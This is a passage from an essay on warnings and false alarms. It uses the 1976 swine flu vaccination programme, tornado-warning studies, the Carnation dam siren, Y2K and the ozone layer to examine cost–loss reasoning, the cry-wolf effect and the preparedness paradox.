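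Trust mattered most where high levees made floods rare, because people had little memory of floods and forecasters had few chances to prove themselves right. Under the model's assumptions, trust would be even harder to maintain for a catastrophe that has never happened, since every warning before it would lower trust. Both models assume that false alarms make people less likely to heed warnings, but researchers who tested this have found mixed results.

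### The 1976 swine flu vaccination

A common objection to the cost–loss rule is that protective measures can also harm people. The 1976 American vaccination programme against swine flu is a good test of this objection because researchers later measured the harm.

That January, many recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with respiratory infections. One, who had refused to go to hospital, died after an overnight hike. On 12 February, CDC's laboratory reported that he and three others had had swine flu. According to *The Swine Flu Affair*, a review Neustadt and Fineberg wrote for the US health secretary in 1978, this caused concern because the virus had apparently spread from person to person, people under 50 had no specific antibodies against it, and experts believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Up to 500 recruits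 had been exposed to the virus and 13 had fallen ill with it, but a search elsewhere found no other human-to-human spread.

CDC's outside advisers met on 10 March. Most put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they didn't tell each other their figures. They had to decide quickly about making a vaccine, because manufacturers grew it in fertilised hens' eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters, after which they could not have resumed production for several months. One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would lead them to stockpile the vaccine instead of using it. CDC's director, David Sencer, who chaired the meeting, did not pursue the question. He then wrote a memo recommending a plan to vaccinate 213 million people in three months.

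President Gerald Ford announced the programme later in March, and Congress provided about $135 million. The manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the government protected them against claims for injuries. Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later, three people over 70 died shortly after vaccination at the same Pittsburgh clinic, and nine states suspended vaccination, although investigators found no link. In November, doctors in Minnesota and elsewhere began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, in vaccinated people. On 16 December the government suspended the programme. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine, and the only new case of swine flu without a direct link to pigs was in Missouri.

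*Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979) reports that a nationwide search found 1,098 people who had developed the syndrome between October and January, 532 of whom had recently been vaccinated. Some would have fallen ill anyway, and the researchers estimated that the vaccine caused just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, or about 400 cases among 40 million people. About 25 years later, the US Institute of Medicine's Immunization Safety Review committee concluded that the evidence favoured a causal link in adults. According to the committee, about 85% of people with the syndrome return to normal within nine months and 3–5% die. At that death rate, the vaccine may have killed 12 to 20 people.

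These deaths do not show that the decision was wrong. Suppose the government had vaccinated all 213 million people at the same risk. About 2,100 would have developed the syndrome and perhaps 85 would have died. Suppose also that a pandemic would have killed 50,000 Americans, a tenth of the toll in 1918, and that the vaccine would have prevented half of those deaths. Counting only deaths, vaccinating everyone is justified if the probability of a pandemic is above 85/25,000, or about 0.3%. Even the most sceptical advisers' estimate of 2% is well above this threshold.

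The calculation uses an invented death toll and a side effect that officials did not know about in March, and it omits the program's financial cost and the damage to public confidence. Still, it supports the view of Sencer and Millar, two of the officials responsible, in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006) that the vaccine's risk would have seemed small if the virus had spread. The weakness in their case is that the government had a third option, to make the vaccine and wait.

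### Stockpiling the vaccine and waiting

With a stockpile, nobody would have suffered side effects unless a second outbreak occurred. The disadvantage was that a pandemic could spread while health workers were still giving the injections. If *h* is the number of deaths from the vaccine and *d* the number of extra pandemic deaths caused by waiting, immediate vaccination is better when

*p* > *h*/(*h* + *d*).

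If waiting would have lost a tenth of the vaccine's benefit, or 2,500 lives, then with 85 deaths from the vaccine the threshold is 3.3%, which is within the advisers' range of 2–20%. If waiting would have lost half the benefit, the threshold falls to 0.7%, and all the advisers should have favoured vaccinating at once. Alexander's question therefore had no obvious answer, but it deserved discussion.

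CDC's staff and leading sceptics disagreed about the length of the delay. The staff feared that air travel would spread the virus faster than anyone could vaccinate, and immunity took two weeks to develop. The sceptics told Neustadt and Fineberg that states could have planned and completed vaccination within two months of a new outbreak. Sencer and Millar recall that an outbreak at an army base in April 1918 came months before the widespread outbreaks of late summer. A quiet spring in 1976 therefore didn't prove that the danger had passed, but a similar gap after a second outbreak would have left time to use a stockpile.

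In their concluding chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that the government should have separated the decision to make the vaccine from the decision to inject it. Only the first had an urgent deadline. Officials could have announced in advance that vaccination would start after, say, a second outbreak of a certain size. Given what they knew at the time, this seems the better plan, though it depended on the states being able to vaccinate people as fast as the sceptics claimed.

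The same distinction applies to other dangers. Measures differ so much in cost that the same probability can justify some and not others. The table shows this for invented measures, each against a danger with a 2% probability and a loss of 1,000.

| Measure | Cost | Share of the loss prevented | Threshold | Worthwhile at 2%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 1 | 10% | 1% | Yes |
| Stockpiling a treatment | 6 | 40% | 1.5% | Yes |
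| Cancelling a major event | 100 | 80% | 12.5% | No |
| Halting a technology | 300 | 90% | 33% | No |

If a cheap measure is already in place, a drastic one should be judged only by the further loss it prevents. Suppose the event's host has the stockpile, and cancelling would raise the share of the loss prevented from 40% to 80%. Cancelling prevents only another 400, so its threshold rises from 12.5% to 25%.

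By the same logic, someone in 2016 could have supported mosquito control and advice to pregnant travellers but opposed moving the Rio Olympics, without contradiction.

Cheap measures are also usually easier to reverse. A government can use a stockpile later or throw it away, but it cannot take back an injection. But waiting has value only if useful evidence will arrive while there is still time to act. A second flu outbreak would probably have provided such evidence. If a disaster comes without warning signs, or unfolds faster than anyone can respond, putting off a costly measure may leave no time to take it.

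A programme can also be hard to stop. Sencer and Millar concede that making this one a presidential initiative made it harder to change. In 1977 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, recommended that any programme based on very limited scientific data include fixed points for reassessing it.

### Very large losses and very small probabilities

If the loss in the table were 100,000 instead of 1,000, all four measures would be worthwhile at 2%. As the stated loss grows, the threshold falls towards zero, so a speaker who can name any loss can justify almost any measure.

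Some of this reasoning appeared in 1976. Sencer and Millar call the potential cost of a pandemic "inestimable but astronomical" and the risk of unnecessary cost minimal. One adviser, Reuel Stallones, reasoned that the only bad outcome for public health was a pandemic without a vaccination programme. According to *Reflections*, he treated health as an absolute value. This amounts to setting the cost of protection at zero in the cost–loss table, so that any probability of a pandemic would justify protection.

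Officials also refused to put a number on the probability of a pandemic. They told Ford that one was possible but that its probability was unknown, which gave him no reason to reconsider as the months passed without another outbreak. Had they estimated 10% in March, they could have lowered the estimate to 3% by August. Even a pandemic a tenth as deadly as that of 1918 would have been enough to justify vaccination.

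The reasoning becomes much less reliable when the probability really is tiny. If protection costs $1 and the stated loss is $1 billion, protection is justified only when the probability is above one in a billion. It is therefore justified at one in a hundred million but not at one in ten billion, and hardly anyone can tell those two probabilities apart.

Protection might itself cause a disaster. If it has a probability *s* of causing a loss as large as the one it prevents, it is worthwhile only when (*p* − *s*)*L* is greater than *C*. When *p* is 2% and *s* is one in a million, *s* hardly matters. But when *p* is one in a billion, *s* could easily be larger, and nobody would know whether protection made disaster more or less likely. Raising the stated loss does not help, because it increases both the loss that protection might prevent and the loss it might cause.

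Large losses still matter, but so do the evidence for the probability and whether the decision would change across the plausible range. If action is justified above a probability of 1% and informed estimates run from 2% to 20%, people can disagree about the probability and still agree to act. If the threshold is one in a million and the estimates run from one in a billion to one in a thousand, the rule gives no clear answer. Research or monitoring that could narrow the range may then be worth more than an expensive precaution.

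### Who pays and who gains

The cost–loss rule adds up costs and losses as if one person bore them all. That roughly fits the fable, where the villagers who run up the hill also depend on the sheep. It fits 1976 less well, because taxpayers paid for the vaccine and a few hundred people became seriously ill from it, while the protection was meant for the whole country.

CDC had anticipated part of this problem. In January, before the Fort Dix outbreak, it proposed a law to compensate people injured by recommended vaccines, on the grounds that vaccination also benefits the community. Sencer and Millar report that the Surgeon General's office returned the proposal with the handwritten note "This is not a problem." By August, the manufacturers' demands had forced Congress to legislate on liability anyway. Compensation moves the financial cost of an injury from the victim to the public without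 reducing the total harm, so it leaves the threshold roughly where it was. It makes the decision fairer, though money cannot fully make up for paralysis or death.

The people who decide also have their own interests. One CDC official recalled a "no-win situation": the agency would face anger if a pandemic came and accusations of crying wolf if it did not. But a colleague warned Sencer how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator. Officials who expect more blame for a missed catastrophe than for a false alarm have a reason to act at a lower probability than the public would choose. Businesses that would pay for a precaution have the opposite incentive. When either side says only whether a danger justifies action, outsiders cannot tell whether it has judged the probability differently or weighed different consequences.

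## Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

Many forecasters fear the cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms make people less likely to respond to later warnings. A low response alone does not show the effect, because people have other reasons to ignore a warning. Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) lists reasons residents give for refusing to evacuate, including the cost of travel, dangerous roads and the fear of looters. To find a cry-wolf effect, a study has to show that people would have responded more if there had been fewer false alarms.

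Studies also differ in what they count as a response. Some measure people's trust in the source of the warnings or their plans for the next one. Others record what people did, or how many died or were injured. A change in one of these measures doesn't necessarily change the others. People who distrust the weather service may still go down to the basement because it takes only a minute, and people who intend to take shelter may be asleep when the warning comes.

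### Cancelled shocks

Much of the research goes back to Shlomo Breznitz, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, who published the book *Cry Wolf* in 1984. He threatened volunteers with a painful electric shock and then cancelled it. According to Nautilus, a science magazine, he found that every false alarm made the warnings less credible. In some of the experiments, volunteers received three warnings over the three minutes before the shock was due, and they could protect themselves at any point. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began.

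A cry-wolf effect is easy to produce in a laboratory. The volunteers knew for certain when an alarm had been false, and the next alarm came from the same source. Outside the laboratory, people may never learn whether a warning was false.

### Tornado warnings

Tornadoes are the most studied case, because false alarms are common and their share of warnings varies from place to place. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compares the casualties of tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios. It estimates that a tornado kills 12–29% more people and injures 14–32% more when the ratio is one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical gap between an area and the average). It also estimates that a fall in the national ratio over the period reduced deaths by 4–11%.

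These effects are large, and they persisted when the economists calculated the ratio over different areas and periods. But casualty figures do not show whether people ignored the warnings. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways the analysis could not capture. For instance, where storms are hard to read on radar, forecasters might issue more false alarms and also give poorer warnings of real tornadoes.

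Trainor, Nagele and colleagues came closer to measuring behaviour in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015). Between 2008 and 2010 they telephoned 804 people in 17 American counties, usually within a month of a tornado or tornado warning there, and asked what they had done. They then compared the answers with each county's false alarm ratio over about three years. For every 10 percentage points added to the ratio, the odds that a person had taken any protective action were about 18% lower, and the fall in sheltering was steeper. If 60% of people would otherwise have taken some protective action, 18% lower odds would mean that about 55% did.

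The finding is weaker than it would seem from the number of interviews, because the researchers were in effect comparing 17 counties, each with one ratio. The events ranged from violent tornadoes to two false alarms, and the researchers did not adjust for the storms' strength. Only 11% of the households in the sample took part. Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution" about the result.

It is also puzzling, because people seemed unaware of the false alarms that were supposedly influencing them. When asked to rate how frequent false alarms were in their area on a scale from 1 to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, although the true false alarm ratio was above 50% in most of the areas. Their answers did not track the true ratio or predict whether they had acted.

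In a large regional survey, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015, *False Alarms and Missed Events*) found that people who thought their warning system made more errors trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would protect themselves after a hypothetical warning. Unlike Trainor and colleagues, they found that people's impressions of these errors partly reflected the warnings and tornadoes they had actually experienced. But it is uncertain whether perceived errors reduce trust, since people who already distrust an agency may remember more of its mistakes. People also don't always do in a real emergency what they say they would do in an imagined one.

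*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), the largest of these studies to compare official records with reported behaviour, found no cry-wolf effect. It used four online surveys of 4,162 people in 12 southeastern states, conducted in the summer of 2016. On average, respondents put their local false alarm ratio at 39%, when it was about 87%. Their estimates did not correlate with the true figures, and the true ratio did not predict whether people had taken action after an earlier alert.

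People who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted, but this doesn't show that false alarms encourage people to take shelter. People who thought the alerts were accurate were also more likely to have acted, and the two beliefs were almost unrelated. Perhaps people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and also take more precautions.

Lim and colleagues' study does not seem to have missed an effect simply because it was too small. Their p-values imply that a false alarm ratio 10 points higher lowered the odds of acting by about 6% at most, and may have raised them. Trainor and colleagues' estimate of 18% has a margin of error from about 7% to 28%. The two results therefore only just conflict, and the margin around the 18% is probably too narrow because it is based on 17 counties. However, Lim and colleagues relied on people's memories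 of alerts that may have been years old. About 30% of their participants also lived in counties where every warning had been a false alarm, and few lived where the ratio was low, so their surveys provide little evidence of how people would behave if most warnings came true.

### Experiments with known numbers of false alarms

An experimenter can avoid many of these problems by deciding who receives the false alarms. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) analysed the choices of 354 students who each played the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and not salting them on a freezing night brought a $5,000 penalty. By the cost–loss rule, salting was worthwhile when the chance of frost was above 20%.

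Most of the students received advice from a computer, which recommended salting whenever the chance of frost reached a threshold that differed between groups. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives the detailed results. A compliance score of 1.00 means that students who saw the advice made choices matching it no more often than students who had not seen it.

| Threshold | Recommendations to salt | False alarms | False alarm ratio | Freezing nights missed | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance score |
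|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

In LeClerc and Joslyn's study, students who received 38 false alarms in 56 recommendations (68%) trusted the forecasts less, followed the advice less and made costlier decisions than students who received 29 in 45 (64%). Reducing the rate further, to 60%, made no significant difference. LeClerc and Joslyn call the effect moderate and say false alarms may be a "subtle contributing factor" when people disregard weather warnings.

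The students who followed the advice less may have been acting reasonably. Lowering the threshold from 20% to 10% produced 11 extra recommendations, of which nine were false alarms and two were correct. Acting on all 11 would have cost $11,000 and avoided $10,000 in penalties, a net loss of $1,000.

The students who received the fewest false alarms reported the highest trust, by a very small margin, so their advice would have ranked first on trust alone. But it had no influence on their choices, and it had failed to warn them of 11 of the 18 freezing nights.

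In an earlier version of the game, the computer recommended salting on 42 nights out of 60, and 25 of these were false alarms. LeClerc reports that students followed its advice for an average of three nights before abandoning it. They would have saved money by continuing to follow it.

In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) reported a larger online experiment with 2,000 British residents. In each of ten imaginary seasons, participants saw a forecast of the chance of extreme weather, with a warning if the chance was 60% or more. They then said how many of their 500 points they would give up for protection. Anyone without protection would lose all their points in an extreme season, and participants could exchange the points they kept for real money.

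For the first nine seasons, one group received accurate forecasts, one received too many warnings and one received too few. In the tenth season, all the forecasts were accurate. The table shows the average number of points each group was then willing to pay.

| Forecasts in the first nine seasons | After a warning | After no warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 | 170 |
| Many false alarms | 305 | 170 |
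| Many misses | 349 | 202 |

False alarms reduced the response to a warning by about 8%. A computer assigned the forecasts almost at random, which is good evidence that the false alarms caused the fall. The fall was small given how bad the forecasts were, and participants still trusted the warnings far more than their record justified. Only about 42% of the early warnings had come true in the false-alarm group, compared with about 75% in the accurate group. Someone who knew these figures and was indifferent to risk would have offered about 210 points after a warning in the false-alarm group, compared with about 370 in the accurate group.

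Their reluctance lasted, however, and false alarms in the first three seasons reduced payments in the tenth about as much as more recent ones did. Recent misses had more effect than early ones. Both kinds of error affected payments less than the stated probability did, and participants who had seen many false alarms still paid more when that probability was higher.

A newer laboratory experiment, reported in Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee's *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, also suggests that people tolerate false alarms fairly well. Participants decided how much to pay for warnings of differing quality. They paid less for worse warnings, but the difference was smaller than the researchers' theory predicted. When the event was unlikely, participants gave too little weight to the cost of false alarms.

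### Why the results conflict

One reason people's estimates are so far from the official false alarm ratio is that agencies and the public do not count the same events. The National Weather Service records a false alarm when no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force, but it has no routine way of telling people afterwards. A family that sheltered may never learn that a tornado touched down at the other end of the county, and may assume the warning was a false alarm. The official ratio could still affect people who do not perceive it, perhaps by giving them a vague sense that nothing ever happens, but the effect is likely to be weak and hard to measure.

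People also judge a false alarm by its cause. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what the term meant, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that did not happen, as when a funnel cloud fails to reach the ground. Another 35% described a warning without good cause, and some of them spoke of lies. The remaining answers included siren tests and the view that there is no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes. The same false alarm could therefore damage the forecaster's reputation with one person but not another. *False Alarms and Near Misses* advises agencies to explain what happened, because people who understand the reason for a false alarm are usually no less likely to respond to the next warning. It also distinguishes a single false alarm from a series, which people may not keep excusing even when each one is explained.

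In the surveys by Lim and colleagues, relief and gratitude rose sharply after a false alarm about a tornado, while anger hardly changed. About 58% said they would be more likely to listen to later warnings and follow the instructions. Another question found that 44% would be more critical of later warnings, but people can be more critical of warnings and still follow them.

Missed events also complicate the comparison. A system may have few false alarms because it issues fewer warnings, as in the road-salting experiment, and people notice the disasters it misses. American forecasters accepted more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms when they raised their threshold for tornado warnings, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and shorter notice did about equal harm, so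 the weather service could not expect to save lives merely by trading one for the other.

The effect of misses also depends on what people conclude from them. Ripberger and colleagues linked perceived misses to lower trust, but in the British experiment misses made people spend more on protection, even after a warning, apparently because they had learned that the forecasts understated the danger. People can lose trust in a forecaster and become more cautious as a result.

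Finally, surveys can overlook people who no longer receive warnings. Jeannette Sutton, who studies disaster warnings at the University at Albany, told Nautilus that too many alerts about missing people could lead someone to switch off phone alerts and then miss a warning about a deadly tornado. People can also stop using warning apps. *Check or reject?* (von der Linde, Göcke and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that people will use such apps only if they trust them.

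### The dam siren at Carnation

The cry-wolf effect is much easier to see in Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people in Washington State. It lies downstream of a 60-metre dam owned by the city of Seattle. If the dam failed, a wave about nine metres high could flood the town, and residents would have at most an hour to leave. A test siren sounds every Wednesday at noon.

In July 2020, a town's warning siren went off and a recorded voice announced that the dam had failed. Cars soon filled the roads out of town. The siren sounded for more than 40 minutes before residents learned that a crew working on the system had set it off by accident. After the sixth false alarm, the town declared a state of emergency to press Seattle for repairs. By late March 2024, there had been eight.

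Each time, Mayor Jim Ribail drove to the evacuation site on higher ground. "Nobody's coming up," he told Nautilus. Collienne Becker, who in 2020 had thought she was going to die, said she would now wait and try to find out whether an alarm was real.

Nobody appears to have counted the people who left on each occasion, so the evidence is a few residents' memories. But it compares the same town, siren and danger over time, which avoids the differences between counties that complicate the tornado studies. The contrast between jammed roads and an empty evacuation site is also too large for faulty memory to explain.

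Carnation lacked almost everything that softens the effect elsewhere. The whole town heard the siren and soon knew it had been wrong. The message had stated as fact that the dam had failed, so nobody could defend it as a fair judgment of an uncertain danger. Faulty equipment or human error kept causing false alarms, and no real dam failure had ever occurred to restore the siren's credibility.

The residents were right to conclude that the next siren would probably be false. Suppose the dam has a 1 in 10,000 chance (an invented figure) of failing in any year, and the siren would certainly sound if it did. With two false alarms a year, only about one siren in 20,000 would be real. Leaving might still be worthwhile. If an evacuation takes two hours and staying during a real failure would shorten someone's life by 40 years, the cost–loss rule supports leaving whenever the chance that the siren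 is real is above about 1 in 175,000. Checking first is sensible only if the answer comes quickly, and in 2020 getting an answer took most of the time people would have had to escape.

The director of Carnation's senior centre, however, said that the false alarms had left it better prepared to evacuate. Reactions were also divided in Hawaii in 2018, when a state agency mistakenly sent phones an alert about an incoming ballistic missile and took 38 minutes to correct it. In a later survey, at least one person said they could never trust the agency again, while others said they would be more ready to take precautions next time.

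### Dangers that have never occurred

Tornado warnings are frequent and local, and people usually know within an hour or so whether a tornado has come. People have warned for decades of some other dangers, such as a nuclear world war, that have never happened. Lim told Nautilus that responses to tornado alarms may not be a good guide even to responses to an unprecedented dam failure, which would be local and quick like a tornado.

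People's impression of how often warnings fail probably differs from the true record for catastrophes, as it does for tornadoes. The National Weather Service publishes a false alarm ratio that researchers can compare with public opinion, but there is no complete list of warnings about human extinction. People's impressions of those warnings are therefore likely to depend on a few famous failures, such as Ehrlich's prediction of mass famine. Explaining a false alarm probably helps with catastrophe warnings too, but it is harder. Meteorologists can often show why a storm produced no tornado, whereas experts may still disagree decades later about why there was no nuclear war.

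The flood simulations suggested that trust is hard to maintain when there are no correct warnings to offset the false alarms. The British participants remembered early false alarms for a long time, which suggests that a few years without warnings may not restore trust.

A warning about a distant danger, such as Morgenthau's, may have no expiry date, unlike a tornado warning. The public may stop believing it long before those who issued it would admit to being wrong. During a storm, people may give up on a warning within minutes. Black and Ashley (2011) describe an earlier finding by Simmons and Sutter that tornado warnings saved the most lives when they came 10 to 15 minutes ahead. Much longer notice was associated with more deaths than no warning, possibly because people decided the danger had passed.

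A household can shelter from a tornado in a few minutes without anyone's agreement, but reducing the risk of nuclear war or a disaster caused by AI takes laws, money and cooperation between governments over many years. None of these studies measured whether false alarms reduce support for such measures. Each participant in the experiments also heard from only one source of warnings, whereas warnings about a long-term danger come from many people who often disagree. The experiments therefore don't show whether one person's false alarm makes the public less willing to believe the others.

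## The preparedness paradox: telling prevention from exaggeration

A warning can also lose the public's trust because it worked. This is the preparedness paradox: successful prevention makes the danger look exaggerated.

The paradox is strongest when people act early, because a smaller outbreak leaves less evidence that the response was needed. Suppose each patient in a new epidemic infects two others on average. By a formula in *Mechanics of Pandemics* (2026), acting one generation interval sooner (roughly the time between one infection and the next) means about 63% fewer cases when the measures begin. If each patient infects three others, the reduction is 86%.

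*Mechanics of Pandemics* calls this the "prevention paradox", as the German virologist Christian Drosten did in 2020 when people complained that Germany had overreacted to COVID-19. In its older meaning, which *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* attributes to the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, the term describes a measure that greatly benefits a population but offers little to each participant. Day and Dennis, writing for the Wharton business school, use "paradox of preparedness" differently, for credible warnings that nobody acts on.

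### An excuse for any failed warning

Anyone whose predicted catastrophe doesn't happen can appeal to the paradox and say, "It would have happened without us." That is as easy to say about a danger that never existed as about one that somebody averted.

A quiet outcome can't by itself favour prevention over exaggeration. If the danger was never serious, a quiet outcome was certain. If the danger was serious and the precautions had an 80% chance of working, a quiet outcome had an 80% chance. It therefore favours exaggeration by 1.25 to 1. Even if the precautions were certain to work, a quiet outcome would favour neither explanation.

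*Mechanics of Pandemics* says the only way to resolve the paradox is to present the absence of illness as a sign that the intervention succeeded. Without other evidence this is bad advice, because illness is also absent after an unnecessary intervention. The table lists five kinds of evidence that can help distinguish the two cases.

| Evidence | What to expect if prevention worked | How it can mislead |
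|---|---|---|
| Places that prepared less | More harm there | They may have been less exposed, or have benefited from other people's precautions |
| Faults found and fixed beforehand | Some would have caused serious harm | Most faults may have been trivial |
| A stated mechanism | Each step is observable, and the harm falls after the measure begins | A real mechanism may explain only a little of the fall |
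| A model of the world without the measure | Much more harm, from a model that also fits what did happen | People might have acted anyway |
| Conditional forecasts published in advance | Forecasts for those who acted and those who did not both fit the record | Often everyone acts, so nobody can check the other forecast |

Timing alone can rule out a claim of prevention. The 1976 vaccination programme cannot explain why swine flu did not spread that spring and summer, because nobody received the vaccine until October.

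### The year 2000 computer problem

Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits. In an example from Loeb's *New Initials, Old Issues* (2026), a computer calculates the age of someone born in 1950 by subtracting 50 from 99, which gives 49. A year later it subtracts 50 from 00 and gets −50. Some systems would ignore such a result, some would store it as if correct, and some would stop working. In the late 1990s many people feared that power, banking and transport would fail together on 1 January 2000.

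Nobody knows the total cost of the Y2K repairs. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, cites about $100 billion for the United States and a journalist's estimate of $500 billion for the world. The committee judged the spending necessary. Hardly anything serious went wrong, and people have argued ever since about whether the repairs were the reason.

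The best evidence that the repairs were needed comes from engineers who tested systems by setting their clocks forward. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) gives several examples. In 1998, a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down. When Chrysler ran the same test at an assembly plant, the security system would not let anyone in or out. Britain's defence ministry found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missile would not have fired. Thomas led the accountancy firm Deloitte's international work on the problem, so he had an interest in that work's reputation, but these test failures are good evidence regardless of who reports them.

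Such tests show that particular systems would have failed, but not that society would have broken down. Other tests suggested that faults were much rarer than people had feared. Kraft, the food company, examined 832 industrial controllers and found that only 83 used dates, of which about three had a problem. The Senate committee reports that experts in late 1998 and early 1999 had expected 2–3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside machinery, to fail. Analysis of tests in late 1999 put the rate at 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. Repairs cannot explain that difference, because it concerns how many chips were faulty in the first place.

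### What failed anyway

The failures that still occurred give some idea of what the repairs prevented. Many were comic, such as a bill of $91,250 for a video that a computer recorded as 100 years overdue. But a faulty repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours.

Thomas describes one much worse case, in which a computer system in nine British hospitals began to miscalculate women's dates of birth in January 2000. More than 150 pregnant women got wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome, and women at high risk were told they needed no further tests. The error was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusually high number of babies with the condition.

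This case counts against the main alternative to the repairs, which was to fix most systems only when they failed. That approach works only if somebody notices the failure before it does serious harm. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that it would have been enough for all but a few critical systems, and that most of the money was wasted. He may be right about payroll errors, which employees notice at once.

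### How the less prepared countries fared

The comparison between countries is the sceptics' strongest evidence. The UN-sponsored International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) compared 50 countries' spending per telephone line, using lines as a rough proxy for the number of automated systems in each country. Spending per line in 1999 ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, with about $195 in the United States and $97 in Italy. The center found no significant differences in how countries fared.

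People had expected otherwise. In early 1999, the Senate committee thought the most serious effects would probably occur abroad, according to Internet Scout's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. Taskforce 2000, a British body, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks. These were in effect forecasts of what would happen in places that had prepared too little, and they were wrong.

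Those who defend the repairs have three replies. The first is that late starters needed less money. Automatic tools had cut the cost of repairing a line of code from $1–2 in 1996 to a few cents by the end, and engineers elsewhere had already identified the faulty equipment. The second is that many organisations got through the night with temporary measures, such as turning clocks back or working by hand. The third is that countries hid their problems. The Senate committee counted 32 countries that reported no incidents to the cooperation center, although reliable news services had reported some there. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* reports that the committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, said many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk.

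The worst predictions can't be defended with the third reply, because people could have hidden a wrong invoice out of embarrassment, but not a national power cut. The first reply is stronger. Quiggin answers that if Italy could benefit from other countries' work, Australia could have too, instead of spending an estimated A$12 billion. That is a fair criticism of Australia, but not every country could have relied on others, because somebody had to develop the tools and test the equipment first.

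### What people predicted beforehand

Anderson (1999), in *The Millennium Bug*, came closest to publishing a forecast of what would happen without repairs. Three weeks before the date change, he reported a survey of systems at Cambridge University, whose 150 or so departments, institutes and colleges he considered a good sample of small and medium-sized organisations. None of the bugs found by then would have seriously affected the university's work, even if staff had ignored them until January. He concluded that small firms that were doing nothing were behaving rationally, and those firms did have few problems. But scanners and other major equipment at Cambridge needed patches from their manufacturers, so a department that did nothing would still have relied on repairs made by others.

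Anderson had been more worried in July 1998, when he put the chance of no measurable damage to the economy at only 20%. *Why The Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (2017) describes a conference where other specialists were surprised by how few disruptions there had been. None had expected fewer than occurred. They had known about the repairs, so the repairs cannot fully explain why they expected too much trouble.

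Quiggin had publicly doubted the danger in 1999. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur that year, but there were no reports of critical systems failing. He concluded that the best estimate for 2000 was also zero, even without more repairs. The evidence was weaker than this suggests. By the rule of three, a year with no failures is compatible with an expected number of up to three, which on Gartner's estimate would imply about six in 2000. Many organisations had also repaired their critical systems by then, so 1999 did not show what would have happened without repairs.

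Loeb, a historian of technology, calls the Y2K problem a challenge that people met, and said in KSJD's *Y2K looking back on the bug that wasn't* (2024) that those who do what a crisis requires often find it remembered as a joke. Both sides seem to be partly right. The repairs prevented many failures, some of them dangerous, but the fears about embedded chips, small firms and less prepared countries were greatly exaggerated. No one knows how much of the money was well spent. Quiggin complains that Australia accounted for its programme in a 17-page report that did not try to compare costs and benefits. He also observes in *Y2K* that, twenty-five years later, hardly anyone has changed their mind.

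### The ozone layer

The case for prevention is much stronger for the ozone layer, even though no country can serve as an unprotected comparison because the gases that damage ozone spread through the whole atmosphere. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica in 1985. In 1987, the year governments agreed to limit CFCs under the Montreal Protocol, measurements from research aircraft showed that ozone over Antarctica was lowest where a reactive form of chlorine was highest.

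In 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated a world in which nobody had regulated ozone-depleting gases and production had grown by 3% a year. The simulated world had lost 17% of its ozone by 2020, compared with 1980, and 67% by 2065. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in northern mid-latitude summers.

The chemistry in this model is well established, but its assumption that people would not have changed course is doubtful. Governments would probably have acted at some point as skin cancer increased, and the United States had already banned most CFC sprays in 1978, before the treaty. The 67% figure in this scenario therefore overstates what the treaty itself achieved. Estimates over a shorter period are safer because people would have had less time to change course. In 2015, Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues calculated that without the treaty the Antarctic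 ozone hole would have been 40% larger by 2013.

A later violation provided another test. After 2012, atmospheric levels of CFC-11, a banned gas, began falling more slowly than expected, and scientists traced much of the increase in emissions to eastern China. When those emissions dropped, the decline sped up again. Few preventive measures have such clear evidence that the danger depends on whether people comply.

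### How much of the Ebola gap was prevention?

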